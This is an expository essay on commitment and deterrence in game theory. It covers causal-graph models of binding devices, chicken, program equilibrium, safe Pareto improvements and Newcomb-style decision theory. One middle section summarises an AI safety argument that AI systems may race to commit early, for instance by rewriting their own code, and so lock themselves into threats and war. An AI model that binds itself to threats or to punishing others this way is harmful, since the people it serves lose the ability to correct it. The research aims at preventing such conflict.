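*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) draws deterrence as a causal game without a decision about whether to retaliate. The defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and it sends an explicit or a vague warning before the attacker decides. The payoffs depend only on the defender's strength and on whether the attacker attacks. The defender gets 1 if it is not attacked, 0 if it is attacked while strong, and −1 if attacked while weak. Attacking gives the attacker −1,000 against a strong defender and 1 against a weak one.

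In the equilibrium the paper analyses, strong defenders send explicit warnings and weak ones send vague warnings, but the attacker responds only to the defender's strength. A defender that has chosen to send an explicit warning has an expected payoff of 1. If its allies force it to send one whatever its strength, its expected payoff is 0. Forcing the warning leaves the defender's average payoff unchanged, because without it the average is also ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Explicit warnings go with a high payoff only because strong defenders are the ones that choose to send them.

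Vonk and colleagues treat the forced warning as a post-policy intervention and leave pre-policy interventions outside their scope. Commitment works by giving the attacker a reason to change its policy, so this analysis can't show how commitment works. One of their game trees comes closer, because the defender first chooses whether it will follow through on its threat, and the attacker sees this choice. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender chooses to follow through and the attacker stays away. Committing to the threat is then a move in the game, but it never fails and takes nothing from the defender's payoff.

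### Binding as a move in the game

An intervention comes from outside the model, and the commitments that Mishra and colleagues study have no cost and can't fail. A real defender has to decide to bind itself, pay for the device and make sure that the attacker knows about it, and the device may still not work. Their operations for adding variables and changing arrows are enough to put all of this inside the graph. The object-level part of the larger game could look like this:

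| Node | What it holds | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| B | whether the defender binds itself | none |
| K | whether the binding device holds | B |
| S | what the attacker learns about the device | B |
| A | whether the attacker attacks | S |
| D | how the defender chooses to respond | B, K, A |
| R | how the defender actually responds | K, A, D |
| U_D | the defender's payoff | B, A, R |
| U_A | the attacker's payoff | A, R |

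If the device holds, the response to an attack is retaliation, even if the defender would now choose something else. If the device fails, the defender does what it chooses. The arrow from B to U_D represents the cost of the device. If the device works by penalizing the defender instead of limiting what it can do, the model needs an arrow from K to U_D and doesn't need R.

We can solve this game backwards. An unbound defender would concede, so the attacker attacks and the defender gets 0. If the device is free, reliable and visible, a bound defender gets 2. The defender therefore chooses to bind itself. The outcome is the same as under do(Π_D = retaliate), but in the larger game the commitment follows from the defender's payoffs instead of being assumed.

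The two models can give different answers when the device is imperfect. Each row of the next table changes one feature of the perfect device.

| Device | When the defender can use it to deter | Defender's payoff when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Free, reliable and visible | always | 2 |
| Costs c to set up | c is below 2 | 2 − c |
| Holds with probability h, which the attacker knows | h is at least 1/3 | 2 |
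| The defender can undo it at a cost u after an attack | u is at least 1 | 2 |
| The attacker can't see it | never | none |

An unreliable device works like a small threat. A device that fails 60% of the time still deters, because a 40% chance of retaliation is more than enough. The simple intervention can represent such a device by setting the probability of retaliation to h instead of 1. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of h. If a device holds 90% of the time but the attacker thinks it holds 30% of the time, the attacker attacks and the defender expects −0.9, which is worse than if it had never bound itself.

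Attackers have good reason to doubt that a device is real if a fake one looks the same and costs less, as with the faked commitment in the two-by-two game.

Mishra and colleagues define an operation for reversible devices that "unfixes" a decision rule by restoring its original arrows and rationality relation. The analyst decides when to apply it. In the larger game, the defender decides whether to undo the device, and after an attack it will accept a payoff loss of up to 1 to avoid retaliating. If undoing the device lowers the defender's payoff by 0.9, the device is therefore useless against an attacker that knows this, while a loss of 1.1 deters attack completely.

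A cost of binding also brings back Bagwell's problem with noisy signals. If the attacker is sure that the defender has bound itself, the defender can save c by not binding, so no pure equilibrium with binding exists, however small the cost and the noise. A mixed equilibrium can still exist. If the device costs 0.1 and the signal is wrong 10% of the time, the defender binds itself with probability 9/11 and gets 1.88, compared with 1.9 if the attacker could see the device perfectly.

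### Kinds of binding device

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a threat plausible:

- binding oneself irrevocably
- putting up forfeits
- making the victim unsure what would be rational
- appearing to be irrational, or being so.

Only the first two methods bind the defender. In the graph, an irrevocable commitment removes the option to concede, and a forfeit changes the defender's payoffs. The other two methods make the attacker doubt what those payoffs are, or whether the defender chooses best responses. This doubt can be enough to deter the attacker, which stays away if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at least one in three. But if the attacker tests the threat, a rational defender will concede, and that removes the doubt. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art because the payoffs and risks are matters of subjective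 judgement.

An army that burns the bridges behind it destroys its option to retreat, so an enemy that attacks will have to fight it. The American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War had a similar purpose. Schelling describes them as a trip wire, meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States could not stay out of a war there. Slantchev points out that a deterrent threat of this kind can be passive, because the next move is up to the opponent and there is no deadline. Making an enemy retreat is harder. In Schelling's image, the army has to set fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows towards the enemy.

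Once the defender can no longer concede, it has no decision left that could make its threat empty. But it also can't back down if the attack was a mistake. Proving that it can't concede can also help the enemy, because stationing troops in advance to show resolve reveals their position.

**Penalties.** Suppose the defender must pay a third party a fine of more than 1 if it concedes. Retaliation is then its best response to an attack, so the threat passes Selten's test. Unlike a defender that has destroyed its options, this one can still pay the fine and concede if retaliating turns out to be much worse than expected.

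The third party is the weak point, as it was for Schelling's house-buyer. After an attack, the defender would pay the third party up to 1 to cancel the fine. An attacker that expects such a deal will attack, so the fine works only if the third party can't or won't renegotiate.

**Delegation.** The defender can also hand the decision to someone who would rather retaliate than concede, such as an officer with strict orders or an ally with more at stake. In the graph, the decision node D then belongs to a new agent with its own payoff. Schelling lists "headstrong allies" among the things that make a limited war harder to control.

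Like the automated hiring system, the delegate doesn't need to be completely independent. The threat fails only if the defender can overrule the delegate more than two-thirds of the time. But a delegate eager to retaliate has less reason to check whether an attack was a mistake, or whether it happened at all.

**Reputation.** A defender that will face other attackers may retaliate to influence them. Suppose that after each encounter there is a probability δ of another one, with a new attacker that knows how the defender has responded in the past. If the defender has ever conceded, every later attacker attacks, and the defender gets 0 from then on. If it retaliates, it loses 1 now but expects 2 from each later encounter, or 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3.

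In the graph, reputation adds an arrow from the defender's response to the next attacker's decision. The defender's rule still isn't fixed, because the defender retaliates only as long as it values the future enough. The result also depends on what attackers expect. If they all ignore the past, the defender gains nothing by retaliating, so it concedes every time and they are right to attack. Selten showed in 1978 that deterrence also fails when the number of encounters is fixed. The defender has no reputation to protect in the last encounter, so it concedes. The attacker in the second-to-last encounter knows that retaliating can't deter the last attacker, so it attacks too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first encounter.

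## Two agents that can both commit

So far only one agent has been able to bind itself. When both agents can, each wants to lead, and their attempts to do so can leave both worse off than if neither could commit. This happens in chicken, the game of the two drivers. In the version below, each cell gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
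| Agent 1 goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two pure equilibria, each with one agent going straight and the other swerving. The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, which is the natural one to expect when nothing distinguishes the agents. If the opponent goes straight with probability q, an agent expects 3 − 2q from swerving and 4(1 − q) from going straight. These are equal at q = 1/2, where each agent expects 2 and they crash a quarter of the time.

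If only agent 1 can commit, it visibly binds itself to going straight. Agent 2 then swerves, because swerving gets it 1 and going straight gets it 0, and agent 1 gets 4.

### When both try to lead

Both agents now decide whether to bind themselves to going straight, without seeing each other's decision. Each then learns what the other decided, and an agent that is still free swerves if its opponent is bound. If both are free, they play the symmetric equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

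| | Agent 2 stays free | Agent 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays free | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 commits | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing whether to commit is therefore another game of chicken, with a payoff of 2 where the original had 3. If the opponent commits with probability c, an agent expects 4(1 − c) from committing and 2(1 − c) + c = 2 − c from staying free. In the symmetric equilibrium these payoffs are equal, so c = 2/3 and each agent expects 4/3.

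The agents crash if both commit, which happens 4/9 of the time. Both stay free 1/9 of the time, and a quarter of those cases also end in a crash. The total chance of a crash is 4/9 + 1/36 = 17/36, or about 47%. Being able to commit lowers each agent's payoff by a third and nearly doubles the number of crashes. An agent can't avoid this loss by announcing that it will never commit, because its opponent would then always commit and leave it with a payoff of 1.

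Letting a public coin toss decide which of two free agents swerves reduces the damage done when both can commit, but doesn't remove it. With the coin toss, each agent expects 2.5 when neither can commit. When both can, each commits with probability 3/5 and expects 1.6, and they crash 36% of the time.

### Who learns of a commitment in time

In the graph, the two commitments are do(Π₁ = straight) and do(Π₂ = straight). They act on different nodes, so applying them in either order gives the same game, in which both agents are bound to go straight and crash. Committing first helps an agent only if the other agent sees the commitment while still free to choose. The framework of Mishra and colleagues can compute the outcome for any order of the commitments and any assumption about who sees them, but not whether the agents would make them.

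As with the defender's binding device, we can add that choice to the graph by giving each agent a decision, B₁ or B₂, about whether to bind itself. Both have arrows into D₁ and D₂, because the agents know who is bound when they act. With no arrow between B₁ and B₂, we get the calculation above. With an arrow from B₁ to B₂, agent 2 knows whether agent 1 is bound before deciding whether to bind itself, so agent 1 commits and gets 4. Each agent wants the arrow to run from its own binding decision to the other's.

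Agents might crash less if they often see each other's commitments in time. Let s be the chance that, when both try to commit, one learns of the other's commitment in time and gives up. Each agent is equally likely to give up. When both try to commit, each agent then expects a payoff of s × (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5s, instead of 0. The table gives the symmetric equilibrium for different values of s.

| Chance of learning in time | Each agent tries to commit | Expected payoff | Crashes |
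|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.33 | 47% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.20 | 52% |
| 40% | always | 1.00 | 60% |
| 80% | always | 2.00 | 20% |
| 100% | always | 2.50 | never |

A little visibility makes things worse, because it makes trying to commit less dangerous and so more attractive. Until s reaches 80%, the agents are no better off than they were without the power to commit.

### Committing before thinking

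Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, that agents can have reason to commit early, even before they have thought much. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

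By "first" he means earlier in the process of learning about the other agent, not earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other over time while making its own choices, and it yields to any commitments it has already learned about. Learning more about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, so it has a reason to commit before learning more.

In chicken, when a bound agent meets a free one, the bound agent gets 4 and the free one gets 1. Suppose an agent is sure to be first if it commits now, but has a chance e of choosing such a bad commitment that it gets 0. If it stops to think, it will avoid the mistake but has an even chance of being second. It expects 4(1 − e) from committing now and 2.5 from thinking, so it commits now even if e is as high as 37%. If its opponent reasons in the same way, both may commit without knowing that the other has, and crash.

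Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither agent means to be aggressive. Two AI systems each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two standard formulas for a fair division can give different answers. Years later the systems meet, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war.

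One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would gain if everyone waited to learn more, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, which a person can't do, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against or care less about their reputations.

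A stronger reply is that an agent can refuse with some probability instead of always giving in or always refusing. In chicken, it can adopt a policy of going straight with probability just over 1/2 against any opponent that has committed to going straight. The opponent then expects just under 2 from committing, less than it expects if nobody commits. The same method limits the damage from disagreements about fairness. If two agents are dividing 10 and one demands 6, the other can accept with probability just under 5/6. The first agent then expects slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split, and the two lose the 10 only about one time in six.

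But this policy is itself a commitment. Once an opponent is bound, swerving gives an agent 1 for certain, while sticking to the policy gives it about 0.5. The policy also deters only opponents that learn of it before they bind themselves. An opponent that committed earlier, expecting to meet someone softer, will still go straight, and the two will crash about half the time.

The argument for commitment races is therefore stronger the more agents expect others to give in to whatever commitments they find, rather than resist. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and wasn't certain that the problem was big. The calculations for chicken support his claim that racing can hurt everyone, but they assume that agents choose best responses and can bind themselves instantly and without losing any payoff.

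### Commitments that depend on each other

Two agents that bind themselves to going straight are certain to crash. They could do better with conditional commitments, such as "I swerve if you are bound to swerve, and otherwise I go straight". A fixed decision rule can't express this condition, because an agent in chicken observes nothing before it acts, so its rule is just a probability of going straight. The intervention do(Π₁ = π₁) also deletes the arrow from Π₂ to Π₁, so the first agent's rule can't depend on the second's.

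The second of Mishra and colleagues' primitive interventions can replace an agent's rationality relation with one that has different parents, so it covers conditional commitments. Here the new relation keeps the arrow from Π₂ to Π₁ and drops the one from Θ₁. It sets Π₁ to "swerve" if Π₂ makes agent 2 certain to swerve, and to "go straight" otherwise. If agent 2 knows this and is free to choose its rule, it gets 3 by choosing to swerve with certainty and at most 1 with any other rule. Both agents therefore swerve and get 3 each. If agent 1 had committed unconditionally to going straight, it would have got 4 and agent 2 would have got 1.

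If both agents make conditional commitments, Π₁ and Π₂ form a cycle, and the two relations may not determine what happens:

- **Several solutions.** Both agents commit to swerving only if the other is bound to swerve. It is consistent for both to swerve, and equally consistent for both to go straight. Nothing in the commitments selects one of these.
- **No solution.** Agent 1 makes the same commitment, but agent 2 commits to doing the opposite of what agent 1 is bound to do. If agent 2 swerves, agent 1 must swerve, so agent 2 must go straight. Agent 1 must then go straight too, so agent 2 must swerve.

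The ordinary cycle between best responses can also have several solutions, but Nash proved that in a finite game it always has at least one if agents can randomise. Conditional commitments have no such guarantee. Mishra and colleagues state that their algorithm finishes whenever the agents' rationality relations are sure to have a solution, but that doesn't cover the second pair.

### Programs that read each other

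The cycle disappears if each commitment depends on the text of the other commitment instead of on the resulting behaviour. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each agent submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither agent could do better by submitting a different one.

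In the prisoner's dilemma used by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the other program defects. The player that switched then gets 2 if its new program defects and 1 if it cooperates, so neither player gains by switching. Without programs, cooperation is never a best response in this game.

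We can draw this as a graph by adding a node for each program, with arrows from both programs into both decision rules and no arrow between the decision rules. The texts are fixed before either program runs, and comparing them takes a finite number of steps, so the decision rules always have exactly one solution. The difficulty can return if the programs run each other instead of comparing texts. If each begins by simulating the other, neither finishes.

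A cycle remains one level up, where each agent's best program depends on which program it expects the other to submit. Choosing programs is an ordinary game, and it usually has many equilibria. For example, if both agents submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by changing its program alone.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a "commitment folk theorem" for conditional commitments more generally. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises such results as showing that agents can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In chicken, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, so the agents can reach 3 each, 4 and 1, or 2.5 each by tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

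This makes good outcomes possible but doesn't help the agents choose between them. For example, agent 1 might submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight, while agent 2 submits one that tosses the coin if the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight. Both agents are willing to compromise, but their programs don't match, so both go straight and crash. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance on the text of the program, but they first have to agree on which outcome it should produce.

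The agents also have to trust that the code they read is the code that will run. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium runs into difficulty when agents can't fully inspect the code or when someone can modify it after inspection.

### Agreements that are safe whatever would have happened

Two agents in chicken may reject an agreement that both will swerve. An agent that expects to go straight while the other swerves expects a payoff of 4, so it won't accept the 3 it would get if both swerved. If both agents are this optimistic, no agreement on a particular outcome will satisfy them both, even though they may be about to crash. An agent may also pretend to be optimistic to get better terms.

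Making crashes less harmful isn't a reliable solution either, because it gives the agents less reason to swerve. If stronger cars raised each agent's payoff from a crash from 0 to 0.5, each agent would go straight with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 in the symmetric equilibrium, and its expected payoff would fall from 2 to 1.67.

Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for changes that reduce the harm of conflict without changing how hard the agents bargain. A Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off, and usually makes somebody better off. They call a change a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to do this, however the original game would have gone. The people or countries with a stake in the outcome, called principals, each have a delegate play for them. The principals can't predict how the delegates will play, but they can change the delegates' instructions.

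In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
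| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Being armed strictly dominates being unarmed, so the delegates will arm and play the game in the top left corner, which is a form of chicken. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3, whereas each would get 1 from an unarmed clash.

The countries therefore now instruct their delegates to stay unarmed and to treat an unarmed clash as if it were worth −3 to each country. The delegates then act on the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain.

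The argument that this is safe rests on two assumptions about delegates. Removing strictly dominated actions from a game doesn't change how they play it, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Under these assumptions, each country gets 1 instead of −3 whenever the delegates would have gone to war, and the same payoff as before whenever they would have refrained or made a one-sided demand.

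Each country's expected gain is thus 4 times the probability of war, whatever that probability is. In the symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, so the probability of war is 1/16, and the instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't have to believe this estimate, or agree on any other, to see that neither can lose from the instructions.

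Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could arm and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer implement the agreement as a program equilibrium, in which each country gives the new instructions only if the other does.

In a related idea, a single agent that others might threaten adopts a surrogate goal, which means it starts to care about something harmless as much as it cares about what a threat could really damage. If it gives in to threats against the surrogate just as readily, a threatener has no reason to prefer the real target, and carrying out a threat against the surrogate does less damage. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

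### Improving chicken itself

The desert game has a safe improvement because it has unarmed actions that the delegates would otherwise never use, but Chicken has no such spare actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study what agents can do if they can also promise payments, without relying on delegates that value outcomes differently from their principals. The agents first commit to what they will do and pay after each possible pair of announcements. They then play a *token game*, in which they only announce actions.

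For the agents to play the token game as they would have played the original, each agent's payoffs must be a linear rescaling of its original payoffs. In this section's version of chicken, that rules out any improvement from payments between the two agents. When both swerve, they already get the highest possible total, 6, so neither agent's 3 can rise without lowering the other's. A rescaling that keeps 3 at 3 and raises the payoffs below it must lower the 4. The only rescaling that lowers no payoff leaves them all unchanged.

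The agents can still gain by selling a financial contract to an outsider. They commit to both swerving, whatever they announce, which always produces a total of 6. They then make payments so that each ends up with what its announcement would have earned in chicken, and whoever holds the contract receives the rest:

| Announcements | Agents' payoffs | Paid to the contract's holder |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 0 |
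| One goes straight | 4, 1 | 1 |
| Both go straight | 0, 0 | 6 |

An investor who thinks each agent will announce "straight" half the time expects to receive ½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 2 and might pay that much for the contract. If the agents split the price equally, every payoff rises by 1 and their incentives stay the same. Each then expects 3 instead of 2, as much as if they had agreed to swerve. Any price above zero makes both better off in every case, so they benefit even if they don't agree with the investor's forecast.

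Sauerberg and Oesterheld add conditions that would be hard to enforce. The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to announce "straight". The investor must have no influence on the announcements, and the price must not change what the agents believe about each other. The investor also takes an ordinary risk of losing money.

The same reasoning can help a designer who chooses which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers the case where each game has several equilibria. If every outcome of one game corresponds to a better outcome of the other, the designer can choose between them without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

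### Choosing an improvement and checking it

A game can have many safe improvements, and the agents may disagree about which to use. In the desert game, the countries could agree that an unarmed clash gives Aliceland the desert, for payoffs of 2 and 0. Bobbesia would prefer this to a war that gives it −3, but it would rather have the desert itself. In chicken, the agents have to decide how to share the price of the contract. If each agent commits to the improvement it prefers and the two don't match, they play the original game, which can still end in a war or a crash.

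The race to commit can therefore start again over the choice of improvement. Less is at stake than in the original game, because agents who fail to agree lose only the improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how common the problem is in randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made safe improvements in token games much more common and larger, but it also tended to make bargaining over them harder, since agents can use payments to shift gains between them. Random payoffs may be a poor guide to real disputes, in which the parties' interests usually have some structure.

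The prospect of an improvement can also change how agents behave beforehand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds improvements through "renegotiation". The agents' programs first compute the outcome their default programs would produce. If that outcome is wasteful, such as a crash, they replace it with one that is better for both agents. This is safe for any given pair of default programs. But agents that expect renegotiation may submit more aggressive defaults, and could then end up worse off, like the drivers with stronger cars.

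The guarantee also assumes that everyone follows the agreement, so it protects against uncertainty about how the delegates will play but not against cheating. If Bobbesia secretly keeps an army while Aliceland disarms, Aliceland gets −5, which is worse than the −3 it would get from a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies commitments that others can verify afterwards by comparing what an agent promised with what it did. Such checks reveal cheating, but they deter it only if the cheat then faces a penalty.

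Software delegates can give some proof in advance. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove cryptographically which code they are running. Researchers have attacked these environments by exploiting timing and patterns of memory use. Even a perfectly secure environment would prove only what the delegate inside it is running. Aliceland could be certain that Bobbesia's delegate had the agreed instructions and still not know whether Bobbesia had given an army to somebody else.

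## An agent whose policy is predicted

A follower that can predict what an agent will do doesn't need to watch the agent commit or read its code. The follower responds to the policy it expects, so the agent can gain from having the right policy without binding itself. But the follower may respond long before the agent acts. The agent will then have already received the benefit when it is time to act as predicted, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would do so.

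### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor examined the agent earlier, put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, but not what the predictor expected.

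Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. Agents disposed to take one box get the million whenever the predictor is right, so they average 1,000,000R. Agents disposed to take both always get $1,000, and they also get the million whenever the predictor is wrong, so they average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R). Taking one box pays more on average when

1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R),

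which simplifies to R > 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy the averages are $900,000 and $101,000, and at 99% they are $990,000 and $11,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that many people would still take one.

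The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on R. When the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and either way, taking both boxes gets $1,000 more. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* gives the underlying principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Agents that take one box violate this principle, but most of them get the million if the predictor is good.

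### A promise that the driver has to believe

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, and Parfit offers a large reward for a lift home, which he can pay only once he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he can't convincingly promise to pay, and the stranger leaves him in the desert.

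In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assign numbers to the hitchhiker story. Being left in the desert is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 and can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay is honest. A hitchhiker who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who wouldn't pay expects to lose $990,000. Both make the same promise, but it gets the hitchhiker a ride only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will keep it.

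The hitchhiker's problem is closely related to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In the form that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. They point out that leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs gives the payoffs of the transparent version, if an agent that finds the second box empty takes the $1,000.

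| In the desert | Payoff | With transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves | −$1,000,000 | The second box is empty | $1,000 |
| Rescue, then payment | −$1,000 | Full, and the agent takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Rescue, no payment | $0 | Full, and the agent takes both | $1,001,000 |

Many people nonetheless think that they should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that moral overtones may explain the difference, since a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved their life.

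### Drawing the prediction

The act and the prediction are correlated in Newcomb's problem, but neither causes the other. An ordinary causal graph therefore needs a common cause, the agent's predisposition, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, replace the predisposition with the agent's decision rule:

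| Node | What it holds | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Π | the agent's decision rule | none |
| Θ_P | how the predictor arrives at its prediction | Π |
| D | which boxes the agent takes | Π |
| P | the prediction, and so what is in the opaque box | Θ_P |
| U | the agent's payoff | D, P |

The arrow from Π to Θ_P plays the same role as the arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's in earlier games. The earlier arrow was present because the follower chose a best response, whereas this one represents the predictor's skill, and the predictor doesn't need payoffs of its own. An agent that commits to taking one box before the prediction performs the intervention do(Π = one box), and the predictor responds by filling the box.

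Unlike the decisions in earlier graphs, D has a probability distribution from the start, because some decision theories use what an agent would learn about itself from its own act.

The graph shows how three theories of rational choice differ. Write o for whatever the agent has observed before choosing. Each theory recommends the option with the highest value of a different quantity:

- causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), o]
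- evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, o]
- functional decision theory: E[U | do(Π = π)]

A causal decision theorist varies the act and its effects and holds everything else fixed. The intervention do(D = d) cuts the arrow from the rule Π to the act D, so the act carries no information about the rule or the prediction. If the opaque box is full with probability q, the expected payoff is 1,000,000q for taking it alone and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent takes both.

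An evidential decision theorist treats the act as evidence about its causes and leaves every arrow in the graph. Taking one box is evidence that the agent's policy is to take one box, which is evidence that the predictor filled the opaque box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

A functional decision theorist varies the agent's decision rule. Both the act and the prediction depend on that rule, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one box.

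In the transparent version, the agent sees the prediction before acting, which adds an arrow from P to D. A causal decision theorist who sees a full box takes both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist now does the same, because its choice gives no further evidence about contents it can already see. (MacDermott and colleagues write at one point that causal decision theory recommends one box here, but their table and argument show it recommending both.) A functional decision theorist ignores the observation when calculating and still takes one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents that would take only the full box average $990,010, compared with $11,000 for agents that would take both.

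To get this result, an agent has to choose a rule and ignore what it has seen when it compares rules. MacDermott and colleagues call the second property updatelessness. Without it, an agent that has already seen a full box will pick the best rule given that observation, which is to take both boxes.

### Predicting a rule or an act

The transparent version makes sense only if the predictor predicts the right thing. Suppose it predicts how many boxes the agent will take, and fills the second box if it predicts one. The agent's act can depend on what it sees, so the agent might follow any of four rules.

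| Agent's rule | Which prediction of the act comes true | What a perfect predictor of the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | "one" | fills the box |
| Always take both | "both" | leaves it empty |
| One if full, both if empty | either | fills the box |
| Both if full, one if empty | neither | leaves it empty |

The last rule makes any prediction false, so no predictor can be accurate about an agent that follows it. The third rule makes any prediction true, so accuracy doesn't determine what the predictor will do. Both defects arise because the prediction and the act depend on each other, which creates a cycle in the graph. Pairs of conditional commitments in chicken had the same defects for the same reason.

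Philosophers have sometimes dealt with this by forbidding agents to follow the troublesome rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead require the prediction to depend on the rule. Drescher's predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which every rule specifies. The arrows then run from Π through Θ_P and P to D, and none lead back. An agent that follows the last rule finds the second box empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing.

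### Binding before and after the prediction

A causal decision theorist who is about to meet a 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem expects to get $11,000. If it could bind itself to taking one box before the prediction, it would expect $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a binding device. After the prediction, the device can only cost the agent the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the agent would have to be paid to accept it.

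A single node for the decision rule cannot show this difference in timing, so we split Π into two nodes. Π₀ is the agent's rule when the predictor examines it, and Π₁ is its rule when it chooses. An arrow runs from Π₀ to Π₁, and only Π₀ has an arrow to Θ_P. A commitment made before the prediction sets Π₀ and changes what is in the box. A commitment made afterwards sets Π₁, which has no path to the box.

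A policy-choosing agent doesn't need the device, because it follows the rule it would have wanted to bind itself to. If the predictor can foresee this, the agent gets the same $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this is better than relying on precommitments, which take foresight and sometimes money. They also think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory advises agents to stop using it before they meet a predictor.

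Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence. Their advice changes because the effects of binding change, while the agent's aims stay the same. Parfit took a similar view of self-interest. As Adams (1989) recounts, Parfit thought that people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything, but he didn't conclude that the self-interest theory fails in its own terms. It can be rational to give yourself a disposition that will later make you act irrationally.

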